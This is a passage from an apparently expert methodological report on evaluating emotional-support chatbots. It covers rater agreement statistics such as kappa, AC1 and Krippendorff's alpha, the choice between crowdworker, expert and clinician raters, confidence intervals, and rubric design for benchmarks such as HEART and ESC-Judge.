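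Coding the raters' votes by chatbot is useful when a developer wants to know where X does badly, perhaps with grieving or angry seekers. If kappa is near zero, the votes are a poor guide to this, even if they clearly show that X is better overall.

### HEART's agreement figures

*HEART* reports 79.5% agreement between its human raters and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.673. These figures don't fit a forced choice between two replies. With two possible answers, chance agreement is lowest, at 0.50, when both are equally common, so 79.5% agreement gives a kappa of at most (0.795 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.59. A kappa of 0.673 requires chance agreement of about 0.37, which is possible only with at least three answers.

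Ties could be the third answer. If votes split between models, humans and ties as in *HEART*'s head-to-head results, chance agreement is

0.468² + 0.358² + 0.174² = 0.38,

and kappa is about 0.67, close to the published value. Coding by position fits even better. With random order, A and B would each receive about 41.3% of the votes, which gives a kappa of 0.674. The remaining difference is small enough to come from rounding the 79.5%.

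This is a reconstruction from the published percentages, not the researchers' own account. The three-way split covers only comparisons between a human reply and a model's, while the kappa may also cover comparisons between models. The split may count each pair's overall result instead of individual votes, and the two agreement figures may come from different sets of judgments. The 79.5% figure seems unlikely to be the share of votes that match the majority, because kappa would then be below 0.6 on the same assumptions.

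If the reconstruction is right, the published kappa looks higher than it would for a forced choice with the same raw agreement. A reader who compares 0.673 with the kappa from a study without ties could wrongly conclude that *HEART*'s raters agreed more closely.

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) is a comparable, more clearly documented study. Its two annotators picked the same winner in 72.1% of cases, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.421, almost the same figures as in the invented test. On this evidence *HEART*'s raters agreed unusually often, but raw agreement also depends on how evenly matched the replies are. Raters are likely to agree more when comparing GPT-5 with the original ESConv replies, which are at opposite ends of *HEART*'s ranking, than when comparing neighbours. An average over all pairs can therefore hide poor agreement on the close comparisons that decide the order at the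 top.

### Skewed answers in practice

Answers are skewed when raters choose one much more often than the others, for example when votes are recorded by which chatbot they favor and most go to chatbot X. Chance agreement is then high, so kappa can be low even if raters almost always agree. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox or prevalence paradox.

*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports an extreme case. Two annotators scored the form of AI-written legal summaries, giving the same score 78.6% of the time and never differing by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. Fourteen summaries could produce these numbers if one annotator marked down one summary by a point, the other marked down two different ones, and every other score was the top mark. They would agree on 11 of 14 summaries, or 79%, but chance agreement would be 81%, so kappa would be negative.

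Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in work much closer to emotional support. Their benchmark, *DistressBench*, tests how chatbots respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Three clinicians read replies to 75 simulated conversations and decided whether each reply met a list of specific criteria, such as naming a crisis line. Each clinician made 2,908 judgments. This is a pointwise task, but the same statistics apply to choices between two replies.

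| Type of criterion | Share met | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes a disclaimer | 5% | 92.8% | 0.274 |
| Avoids moralising | 90% | 85.9% | 0.206 |
| Avoids harmful suggestions | 85% | 84.4% | 0.387 |
| Recognises the distress | 75% | 75.1% | 0.332 |
| Shows compassion | 75% | 79.7% | 0.457 |
| Gives useful resources | 64% | 89.5% | 0.771 |
| Calms the situation | 45% | 80.9% | 0.614 |
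| All judgments together | | 83.4% | 0.640 |

The clinicians agreed most often about disclaimers, but kappa for disclaimers was among the lowest. They agreed less often about whether a reply calms the situation than about whether it avoids moralising, yet kappa was three times as high for calming the situation. Raw agreement was lowest on recognising distress, which Rein and colleagues attribute to criteria that did not specify whether a reply had to name the crisis or could simply act on it.

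The table also shows why a single kappa for a whole study can mislead. The seven values average 0.434, well below the 0.640 for all judgments together. Pooling mixes a criterion that replies almost never meet with others that they usually meet, which makes the answers more balanced overall and lowers chance agreement to about 0.54. Part of the pooled kappa therefore reflects that all three clinicians know disclaimers and moralising are both rare. That is real agreement, but it doesn't help to tell a good reply from a bad one on either criterion. The average is the better guide to how well clinicians agree within a criterion, although skewed answers pull it down.

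The same clinicians also rated the safety of 492 individual chatbot turns. Fleiss' kappa was about 0.03, and Rein and colleagues withdrew those ratings. If the clinicians rated nearly all the turns safe, that imbalance could explain much of the low kappa. Checking this would require the raw agreement and the share of turns given each rating.

Kappa can also be low despite high exact agreement when generous raters give mostly high scores. *ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots can remember a user's history over many emotional support sessions. An LLM judge, GPT-4o, scored whole dialogues from 1 to 5, and the paper compared its scores with human ones on 30 dialogues. For a chatbot that looked up relevant past sessions, the scores matched exactly in 86.7% of cases, but weighted kappa was only 0.19. For the same model with the full history in its prompt, exact agreement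 fell to 70%, but kappa rose to 0.57.

Chen and colleagues explain that human scores were close to the maximum, which made kappa artificially low. They conclude from the exact matches that the judge "captures meaningful distinctions". The data don't support that conclusion, because GPT-4o gave the chatbot with lookup an average of 4.90 out of 5, and a judge that gave every dialogue a 5 might have matched the human scores about as often. The low kappa isn't evidence of a bad judge either, since the sample had too few poor dialogues to show whether GPT-4o would have recognised one.

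### Alternatives to kappa

When answers are skewed, some researchers use a coefficient that calculates chance agreement differently. The best known is AC1, introduced by the statistician Kilem Gwet. With two possible answers, its chance agreement is 2 × p_A × p_B, which falls as the answers become more skewed, while the chance agreement in Fleiss' kappa rises. Another is PABAK, short for "prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa", which always sets chance agreement between two answers at 0.50, so PABAK equals twice the raw agreement minus one.

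| Invented test | Coded by position | Coded by chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.44 | −0.04 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.45 | −0.02 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| PABAK | 0.44 | 0.44 |

AC1 is as sensitive to the coding as kappa, but in the opposite direction. PABAK does not change, because it depends only on the raw agreement.

Kappa and AC1 can differ just as much on real data. Annotators in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* answered yes to one question only 11.8% of the time. Kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846, which corresponds to a raw agreement of about 88%. For disclaimers in *DistressBench*, kappa was 0.274 and AC1 was 0.920. Rein and colleagues regard AC1 as the more faithful summary when answers are this skewed.

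A high AC1 on a rare answer doesn't show that raters can spot it. Suppose two clinicians never read the replies and each say "no disclaimer" at random 95% of the time. They would agree in 90.5% of cases, which gives a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.90.

*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that chance agreement follows from a model of how raters would answer if they had nothing in common, rather than being a fact about the data, and that different coefficients use different models. It cites simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several kinds of kappa, which is useful in small studies with skewed answers. It also cites Vach and Gerke's warning that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the quantity being estimated rather than repairing kappa.

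Reporting only the higher coefficient is a mistake. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) gives raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 but leaves out Cohen's kappa because its test sets are skewed by design. This avoids reporting a kappa that could look alarmingly low, but makes it harder to see how well annotators agreed on the rare cases. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside alpha and Cohen's kappa, so that readers can tell real inconsistency from the effect of skew. If it also reported the share of each answer, readers could calculate most of the other coefficients themselves.

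### Labels such as "substantial"

Papers often translate kappa into words. The usual labels come from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

| Label | Range of kappa |
|---|---|
| Almost perfect | Over 0.80 |
| Substantial | Over 0.60 and up to 0.80 |
| Moderate | Over 0.40 and up to 0.60 |
| Fair | Over 0.20 and up to 0.40 |
| Slight | From 0 up to 0.20 |
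| Poor | Negative |

Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on 43% of 149 patients in Winnipeg, giving a kappa of 0.208, which only just counts as "fair".

A more serious problem is that the labels don't account for the things kappa depends on. The same votes in the invented test show "moderate" agreement if coded by position and "poor" agreement if coded by chatbot. *HEART*'s 79.5% agreement is "substantial" with ties as a third answer and "moderate" without them. Farinas and colleagues list the agreement on correctness as "substantial / moderate" because alpha and kappa fall on opposite sides of the cutoff between the two labels.

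Krippendorff usually recommends a stricter standard, an alpha of at least 0.80, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions. If *HEART*'s alpha is close to its kappa, its "substantial" agreement only just passes the lower threshold. These cut-offs are also conventions, but they are at least tied to how a researcher plans to use the data.

The required level also depends on whether the study uses single judgments or combines them. Individual annotators in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* had an alpha of 0.571 when grading replies from 0 to 4, which is too low by Krippendorff's standard. The average grade of a panel had a reliability of 0.802, because individual errors partly cancel out. A standard formula, named after Spearman and Brown, estimates the effect. If single votes have a reliability of r, the average of k votes has a reliability of

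k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

If we take the position-coded kappa of 0.44 as r, the average of five votes has a reliability of about 0.80. This assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If they all overrate the same warm but generic phrases, adding raters will make the result more consistent but not more accurate.

### Confidence intervals

A kappa from a small sample can be far from the value a larger sample would give. In the invented test, agreement on individual pairs ranges from 0.4 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.24. The standard error of the raw agreement is therefore 0.24 / √10, or 0.076. With chance agreement at 0.50, the standard error of kappa is twice that. The 95% interval for kappa therefore runs from about 0.14 to 0.74, which covers labels from "slight" to "substantial".

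This calculation treats the ten pairs of replies as the independent observations. Counting each of the 100 comparisons between two raters as independent would give a much narrower interval, from 0.26 to 0.62, but would overstate the precision. If one pair contains an obviously bad reply, all five raters will probably agree on it, which is little evidence of whether they will agree on the next pair.

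In a larger study, several comparisons also share the same dialogue history. Researchers can allow for this with a bootstrap that resamples whole dialogues. With *HEART*'s 300 histories, a computer would draw 300 at random with replacement, so some would appear several times and others not at all. It would include all of a history's comparisons and votes each time it draws that history, and then recalculate kappa from the full sample. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the kappa values form the interval. Software such as the *krippendorffsalpha* package (Hughes, 2021) can calculate bootstrap intervals for alpha, even when some judgments are missing.

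*HEART* describes bootstrapping by conversation in its methods section but reports its kappa of 0.673 without a confidence interval. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports a kappa of 0.421 with an interval from 0.335 to 0.505, which excludes chance agreement but includes both "fair" and "moderate" values.

Resampling dialogues shows how much the result depends on the choice of conversations, but not how much it depends on the raters. Leaving out one rater at a time and recalculating is a simple way to check this. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha stayed between 0.554 and 0.581 whichever rater was left out, so no single person was responsible for the result. But raters recruited in the same way may share tastes, and this check doesn't show how a different group would have voted.

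## Choosing the human raters

A chatbot's win rate reflects the tastes of the people who voted, so researchers must decide whose tastes to measure. They usually recruit crowdworkers, lay people with some training, communication experts or clinicians. Less often, they ask the people seeking support.

### What each group can judge

In the care home example, a crowdworker can show which reply an ordinary reader prefers. A communication expert can judge which reply better follows the principles of good listening, and a clinician may look first for signs that the woman is at risk. Only the woman can report which reply makes her feel understood.

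| Raters | What their choices can represent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | The impression a reply makes on untrained readers | They may reward good intentions or a pleasant tone |
| Trained lay raters | How well a reply fits the definitions they learned | The result depends on those definitions |
| Communication experts | How well a reply follows professional principles | Seekers may want something else |
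| Clinicians | Safety and clinical suitability | They are hard to recruit and follow different schools |
| Seekers | How a reply feels to the person who needs it | They tend to give high ratings, and researchers can rarely ask them |

Cost often determines who the raters are. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, recruited 150 people through the crowdsourcing site Prolific within a month, for $10 each. They took from November to January to find 23 licensed therapists through mailing lists and personal contacts. Both groups rated LLM answers to real mental health questions above answers by therapists, so the choice of raters doesn't always change which answers are preferred. The LLM answers were longer and more positive in tone, which may have impressed both groups. The crowdworkers were not a cross-section of the public, as 60% of them were under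 35 and 59% had at least a four-year degree.

*HEART*'s methods section gives the number of human raters but not their occupation or training. The raters can't have been the seekers, because the dialogue histories come from ESConv, whose conversations took place years earlier.

When seekers aren't available, researchers can ask raters to imagine being one. In a small pilot for *EMPA* (2026), raters studied a card describing a person's main worry, character and state of mind, then judged whether they would feel understood and supported if they were that person. This focuses raters on the right question, but they are still outsiders guessing, and such guesses can be poor even about simple emotions. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of simulated customer service chats, three outsiders labelled the emotions in each chat. Agreement between their labels and the participants'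 own was low, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21. The outsiders often saw gratitude that the participants hadn't reported, possibly because they took a polite "thank you" at face value.

### Experts, crowdworkers and LLMs on the same conversations

The most detailed comparison of rater groups is *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, which Kumar and colleagues released as a preprint in 2025 and published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. They used 200 conversations, 50 from each of four datasets. Each dataset has its own framework, or set of questions, and there are 21 questions in total: three in Empathetic Dialogues, three in EPITOME, nine in Perceived Empathy and six in Lend an Ear, which the team developed.

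The three experts were co-authors of the paper. Two were senior communication professors, and the third was a junior researcher who had trained with one of them. Each expert gave 1,050 ratings. Most of the 2,844 crowd ratings came from the original studies, and each conversation was rated by 1 to 11 crowdworkers. Three LLMs (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also rated every conversation, and the main results use Gemini.

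Kumar and colleagues found a median weighted kappa of 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between the experts' middle rating and the LLM. For experts and crowdworkers, the median was 0.33. The preprint's discussion gives 0.20, but this appears to be a mistake, since the results section gives 0.33 and the 21 values in the table have that median. The abstract of the journal version gives no kappas but repeats the conclusion that LLMs were more reliable than crowdworkers.

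| Item | Framework | Experts with each other | Experts and LLM | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives practical advice | Perceived Empathy | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explores the seeker's experiences | EPITOME | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encourages the seeker to say more | Lend an Ear | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Would make the seeker feel understood | Perceived Empathy | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
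| Expresses warmth or concern | EPITOME | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Dismisses the seeker's emotions | Lend an Ear | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Demonstrates understanding by paraphrasing | Lend an Ear | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Communicates an understanding of the seeker | EPITOME | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Median of all 21 items | | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Experts agreed most on behaviour visible in the text, such as asking a question or giving advice. They agreed less on whether a supporter had shown understanding, which requires judging what the supporter grasped. In Kellogg Insight's *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026), Matthew Groh, one of the researchers, concludes that LLM judges "are only as reliable as the framework is". Dismissed emotions are an exception, because experts agreed moderately on them but the LLM's ratings barely matched theirs.

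The LLM had some help in matching the experts. Its prompt contained a guide to empathic communication and three examples with experts' scores, which the crowdworkers never saw. The median of three experts' ratings also varies less than one expert's rating, which makes it easier to match. In discussing a similar comparison, *What Users Cannot See* warns that higher agreement with a combined expert score doesn't mean an LLM judge has outperformed the experts.

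Many of the items overlap heavily. Kumar's team measured this with the variance inflation factor, 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of variation in one item that the others predict. The factor exceeded 10 for all three items in Empathetic Dialogues and eight of the nine in Perceived Empathy, so the other items predicted more than 90% of the variation in each of those items. A rater who thinks a reply would make the seeker feel "validated" will almost always think it would make her feel "accepted" too, so nine such questions give much less information than nine unrelated ones.

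### How crowdworkers differed from the experts

Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than experts on 18 of the 21 items. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowdworkers gave supporters credit for meaning well. One supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive because it treats the seeker's trouble as something everyone has. One crowdworker agreed, but three others saw it as validating emotions, encouraging the seeker to say more, or demonstrating understanding.

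In 48% of the conversations that experts judged dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the crowdworkers, because some conversations had as many as 11 of them, and a larger group is more likely to include one unusual answer.

Training lay raters may narrow the gap between them and experts, though Kumar and colleagues argue that it doesn't close it. EPITOME's raters had up to an hour of training and feedback on 100 practice ratings, yet still agreed less with the experts about exploring questions than the experts did with each other. But the median kappa between crowd and experts was 0.51 for EPITOME, even with only one rater per conversation, compared with 0.35 for Empathetic Dialogues, 0.33 for Lend an Ear and 0.19 for Perceived Empathy. This is weak evidence that training helps, because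 the questions and scales differ between frameworks, but it is a reason to test trained lay raters before ruling them out.

### Should experts set the standard?

The case for experts is based on the idea that comforting someone is a skill. In Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy*, Groh argues that people who haven't learned the patterns of empathic communication can't fully recognise them. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier research in which most people wrote only moderately empathic messages when asked to comfort someone. Such people may not appreciate better ones. Experts can also notice when a reply validates too much, for instance by assuring a seeker that she did everything right. Their agreement could probably be higher than 0.58, since the three had little joint training. Communication researchers normally train coders together until they agree well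 enough, and with one established scheme they have reached an alpha of 0.73.

Results from the same team weaken the first part of this argument. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar and colleagues found that lay participants reliably judged that replies meeting expert criteria expressed more empathy. People may be better at recognising a good reply than at writing one.

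For six items in Perceived Empathy, the seekers (the people who had shared their problems) also rated how the replies made them feel. Crowdworkers matched these ratings better than experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. This is the more serious problem with using experts if the aim is to predict what seekers feel.

Kumar and colleagues reply that the match may be artificial. Seekers mostly used the top three points of the seven-point scale, perhaps out of politeness, and crowdworkers also rated generously. The formula for the kind of weighted kappa they used shows how far this explanation can go:

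κ = 2 × r × s₁ × s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + d²),

where r is the correlation between two sets of ratings, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and d is the difference between their averages. If the ratings are unrelated, r is 0 and so is kappa, however generous both groups are. Shared generosity alone therefore can't explain the crowdworkers' 0.33.

A difference in average ratings could explain why the experts did worse. Suppose all standard deviations are one point, and both groups' ratings have a correlation of 0.33 with the seekers'. If the crowdworkers' average equals the seekers', their kappa is 0.33. If the experts' average is two points lower, their kappa is 0.66 / 6, or 0.11. The experts would then be stricter, but just as good at telling which replies seekers liked. Rank correlations would show whether this happened. The sample is also small. With 50 conversations, a correlation of 0.33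 has a 95% margin of about 0.25 either way, and the six items overlap, so they aren't six separate tests.

High ratings from the person receiving help can still be informative. In *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations*, patients rated the clinician's empathy highly, yet their ratings were related to their anxiety, satisfaction and emotional well-being, while clinicians' ratings of their own empathy were not. Part of the relationship may reflect the patients' mood, since the same people reported both the empathy and the outcomes. *Perceived Psychotherapist's Empathy and Therapy Motivation as Determinants of Long-Term Therapy Success* cites two meta-analyses in which patients' ratings of empathy predicted the success of therapy better than therapists' or observers' ratings. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart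 and colleagues, 2018) combined 82 samples with 6,138 clients and found a correlation of 0.28 between empathy and outcome, which corresponds to about 8% of the variation in outcomes.

Seekers can misjudge empathy too. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a study of chatbots that coach people to exercise, some users gave their highest empathy ratings to the chatbot designed to be unempathetic, although the researchers found the difference obvious. The researchers also concluded that users benefited from greater empathy even when they had trouble recognising it.

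Experts are the right standard for whether a reply follows accepted principles of supportive communication, but they can't replace people seeking support in judging whether it comforts the person who receives it. Three experts may also agree simply because they share a school of thought, especially when one has trained with another.

### When clinicians disagree

Clinically qualified raters can still disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the rubric and practising together, then scored 360 LLM replies to mental health questions on eight qualities. The intraclass correlation measures agreement as the share of variation in scores that reflects differences between replies rather than between raters. It was 0.20 for empathy and ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities. The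 psychiatrists disagreed more on replies about suicide than on those about attention disorders.

Interviews showed that the psychiatrists had different priorities. The first was satisfied if a reply couldn't hurt anyone. The second worried that a safe but cold reply would drive people away. The third emphasised the user's culture and wanted the chatbot to state plainly that it was an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, so this psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5 for respecting boundaries. When the first psychiatrist gave a 4 for boundaries, the third almost always gave a 2, and an average of 3 would represent neither view.

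More specific questions may help clinicians agree. The clinicians in *DistressBench* judged narrow criteria and agreed moderately on compassion. Their kappa isn't directly comparable with the psychiatrists' intraclass correlation, but narrow criteria leave less room for a clinician's general philosophy to affect the ratings. Some concepts are still difficult to judge. Two experts in *What Users Cannot See* rated 60 replies, with a kappa of 0.80 on how far each reply soothed the seeker but only 0.40 on how far it endorsed the seeker's view. Lay raters also tend to overlook this kind of endorsement.

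### What carries over to pairwise judgments

Jafari's psychiatrists and all of Kumar's raters gave pointwise ratings. Pairwise comparisons would remove differences in strictness between raters, including the crowdworkers' generosity and the average gap of 1.24 points between the first and third psychiatrists' empathy scores.

Disagreement about what counts as empathy would remain. A crowdworker who mistakes "we all wish things were different" for validation may prefer that reply to a better one. The first two psychiatrists could disagree about whether a safe, cold reply is better than a warm, slightly risky one. The third would often have to call a tie on boundaries, because they gave nearly every reply the same score.

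Kumar's kappas are also likely to predict agreement on pairs poorly for two further reasons. First, each reply in the study belonged to a different conversation, so raters may have agreed partly because some situations call for more empathy than others. That can't help raters agree on a pair, where both replies address the same situation. Second, all the supporters were human, and the conversations in three of the datasets were chosen to include both high and low scores. Replies from two current chatbots may be much more alike, and so harder to rank consistently.

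*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) reports that annotators in pilot tests on everyday conversations, such as tutoring and customer service, struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable. The researchers switched to a yes-or-no question about each reply. Raters may find supportive replies easier to compare, because empathy comes in degrees more obviously than reasonableness does. A pilot with the intended raters would show how often they can't choose.

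### How many raters, and how many per pair

A larger pool of raters makes the result depend less on a few people's tastes, while having more raters judge each pair makes the verdict on that pair more certain.

Suppose raters differ in how often they choose chatbot X, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 15 raters, the number in *HEART*, X's win rate has a standard error of 10 / √15, or 2.6 points, even if each rater judges thousands of pairs. As an estimate for all similar raters, the win rate then has a 95% margin of about 5 points either way. A pool of 100 raters would reduce that margin to 2 points. Subasic and colleagues had five annotators judge each reply and allowed nobody to judge more than 2,000, so their 153,578 sets of ratings required at least 77 people.

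If 70% of all possible raters would prefer reply A, one randomly chosen rater picks A 70% of the time, a majority of three 78% of the time, and a majority of five 84%. If only 55% would prefer A, a majority of five picks it 59% of the time. Five votes are therefore enough to identify clear favourites but not to settle close pairs.

Researchers who only want an overall win rate usually get a more precise estimate by spreading their votes over more pairs. Suppose two chatbots are evenly matched overall and kappa is 0.44. Five votes on the same pair partly repeat each other, which multiplies the variance of the win rate by 1 + 4 × 0.44, or 2.76. As a result, 3,000 votes at five per pair give about as much precision as 1,090 votes on separate pairs. Researchers still need several votes per pair to measure agreement, or to use each pair's majority vote as a reference for testing LLM judges.

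Reliable expert ratings may require larger panels than researchers can easily afford. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts rated simulated Japanese-language counselling sessions. A single expert's reliability was between 0.20 and 0.26 for empathy and three other ratings. The study reports 0.79 to 0.84 for averages over experts, but describes these figures as summaries of incomplete data because only eight to ten experts rated each session. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts a reliability of about 0.69 to 0.76 for nine experts and only 0.43 to 0.51 for three.

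### Culture and language

Most of this evidence comes from conversations in English, including all four of Kumar's datasets. *HEART* acknowledges that its conversations mostly reflect Western norms of expressing emotion and offering support. Culture can affect whether advice seems caring or intrusive, and whether a direct question about family conflict is welcome or embarrassing. Raters therefore need to know these norms as well as the language. Translating a dialogue history can preserve the facts but lose how polite or close the speakers are.

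Adding raters from other cultures to a single pool doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 70% of raters in one country and 40% in another prefer chatbot X. X's win rate is 55% in a pool with equal numbers from both countries and 64% in a pool with four-fifths from the first. Neither figure describes either country, and they differ only because of recruitment. Jafari and colleagues point to DICES, a collection of safety ratings in which raters' demographics predicted much of their disagreement. Researchers who recruit from several cultures should therefore have enough raters in each to report separate win rates.

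## Writing the rubric

A rubric replaces the question of which reply is more empathetic with several narrower criteria. Each criterion describes one quality, such as whether a reply acknowledges the seeker's feelings. An anchor is a sample reply that meets the criterion, and a counter-example is one that fails it.

Examples can help prevent construct leakage, in which a rater's impression on one criterion affects the verdict on another. For instance, a rater who likes a reply's warm tone may also credit it with understanding, even if the reply mentions nothing the seeker said. For this reason, *HEART* gives anchors and counter-examples for each criterion.

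### A criterion from scratch

Suppose researchers want to know which reply shows more understanding. Their first draft might simply read "The better reply shows more understanding." But raters could take "understanding" to mean either grasping what someone said or being kind about it. A more precise version could look like this:

- Criterion: Which reply shows more clearly that the supporter grasped what this seeker described? Look for a connection between things the seeker said. Repeating them is not enough. Ignore warmth, advice and length. If neither reply makes a connection, choose "tie".
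- Sample situation: A student failed an exam but told his parents he passed. They are taking him out tonight to celebrate.
- Anchor: "So tonight you'll have to sit there while they toast something that didn't happen."
- Counter-example: "You failed your exam and told your parents you passed. That must be really difficult."

The counter-example is a near miss. It gets the facts right and sounds attentive, but it only repeats what the student said. "Cheer up!" would be a poor counter-example, because raters would reject it even without a rubric. The anchor is rather dry, which might mislead raters into thinking that warm replies can't show understanding, so a second, warmer anchor would help.

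*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) checks criteria for five properties. A criterion should cover a single behaviour, contain no contradictions, depend only on what the judge can see, describe good and bad replies concretely, and make clear when it applies. Unlike the one-line draft, the longer version gives a concrete sign of a good reply, although raters could still disagree about what counts as a connection.

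Now take a hard pair of replies to the woman whose father is in a care home:

- Warm but generic: "I'm so sorry. That sounds unbearably painful, and I'm here for you."
- Blunt but specific: "He didn't know you last night, and you'll still drive over tonight. Your brother should be doing some of these visits."

Under the one-line draft, either reply could win. Under the longer version, the blunt reply wins because it connects last night's visit with the one she faces tonight. The remark about her brother is advice, so it doesn't count. On a separate criterion for warmth, the generic reply wins. A rater who also picks it for understanding, just because it is kind, is counting warmth twice.

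Neither criterion settles which reply is better overall. Researchers have to decide how to combine the verdicts, including whether a high score on one criterion can make up for a failure on another. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations with users who justified harmful or unethical behaviour, and found that chatbots sometimes showed empathy at the expense of ethical guidance. Such replies might win if the rubric let warmth offset every other failure.

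### HEART's five axes

*HEART* bases its five criteria, which it calls axes, on counselling and communication research. Its researchers consulted clinicians and peer supporters, then revised the axes in pilot tests. The sample replies below are invented for the care home example.

| Axis | What judges look for | Higher-scoring reply | Lower-scoring reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alignment | Sounds like a thoughtful person | "Oh, that's awful. No wonder you couldn't drive home." | "Your situation involves several significant stressors." |
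| Empathic responsiveness | Acknowledges feelings without judging or minimising them | "It must hurt so much when he doesn't know you." | "At least he's being looked after." |
| Attunement | Picks up specific details and emotional signals | "You go every evening, but last night was different." | "Try to stay positive." |
| Resonance | Moves the conversation forward in a helpful way | "Would it help to ask your brother to take one evening a week?" | "These things happen." |
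| Task-following | Stays within a supporter's role and addresses the seeker's needs | "I can't tell whether his illness is getting worse, but the nurses may know." | "He needs stronger medication. Insist on it tonight." |

The axes overlap, partly because *HEART* defines resonance in two ways. The results section uses the definition in the table. The full rubric, which the judges used, describes a reply that feels personally relevant and fits the seeker's goals, identity and situation. That is very close to attunement. In the hard pair, a judge following the full rubric could prefer the blunt reply on both resonance and attunement because it is specific. A tally of axes would then give specificity twice the weight of warmth.

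Human alignment overlaps with empathic responsiveness. *HEART*'s anchor for sounding human begins with "I hear you" and then names the seeker's feelings, so it would work equally well as an anchor for empathy. The original ESConv replies, all written by people, scored 9.5 out of 100 for human alignment, lower than any model. Newly written human replies scored 52.6, and eight models scored higher. The standard is a *thoughtful* human, and some of the original supporters may have typed in a hurry. Even so, if chatbots score higher than people for sounding human, the axis is probably measuring warmth or polish as well.

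Across the 18 entries, the scores for human alignment and empathic responsiveness have a correlation of 0.99. This is weaker evidence of leakage than it looks, because better chatbots tend to do better on everything, and every pair of axes has a correlation of at least 0.84. The judges also made some distinctions between axes, since GPT-5 came first for attunement but sixth for human alignment. *HEART*'s methods section describes a factor analysis of individual replies, which is a better test of whether the axes measure separate skills.

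The instructions to judges may have added to the leakage. Accounts differ on whether judges had to pick a winner on every axis or marked an axis only when one reply had a clear advantage. If two replies are equally safe and a judge must still choose one on task-following, the judge will probably go by general impression.

### How ESC-Judge built its rubric

The counselling theory behind ESC-Judge comes from the psychologist Clara Hill, who calls its three stages exploration, insight and action. Madani and Srihari built its rubric in four steps:

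1. GPT-4o read the chapters of Hill's textbook on each stage and proposed criteria, with definitions and examples of behaviour.
2. Two authors checked the drafts, merged duplicates and flagged vague items. They split "exploration of feelings and thoughts", for example, into one criterion for emotions and one for thoughts and personal stories.
3. GPT-4o rewrote or removed the flagged items, usually within three rounds.
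4. Annotators tried out the rubric on 50 pairs of dialogues. The researchers reworded or dropped any item with a kappa below 0.5.

Nine criteria remained, three for each stage. They include empathic understanding (exploration), noticing whether the seeker is ready for a new perspective (insight) and helping the seeker weigh options (action).

For each criterion, the LLM judge, OpenAI's o1-mini, reads both transcripts and a plain-language definition, explains its reasoning and answers "A", "B" or "tie". It does this twice, with the order of the transcripts swapped the second time. If the two answers differ, the result is a tie. A win counts as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0. The researchers average these scores over the three criteria in each stage and over all simulated seekers, and the chatbot with an average above ½ wins the stage.

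Madani and Srihari tested three models, each with and without a prompt based on Hill's guidelines. Models with the prompt won at every stage. This shows that the judge can recognise Hill's method, but it is little evidence that seekers would feel better supported, because the prompt and the rubric are both based on Hill's guidelines.

The judge matched the "PhD-level annotators", who were two PhD students, in 83% to 86% of decisions. The paper gives three different sets of percentages for the exploration, insight and action stages. The abstract gives 85%, 83% and 86%, while the introduction gives 86%, 85% and 83%. The results section gives 86%, 83% and 85%, which are probably right because they fit the listed case counts.

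Those counts are small, with only 27 to 29 cases left for each stage after the researchers combined the criteria and removed ties. For exploration, 24 matches in 28 cases give a 95% interval of about 69% to 94%. Removing ties also removes cases in which the judge changed its answer with the order of the replies, and these are likely to be among the hardest.

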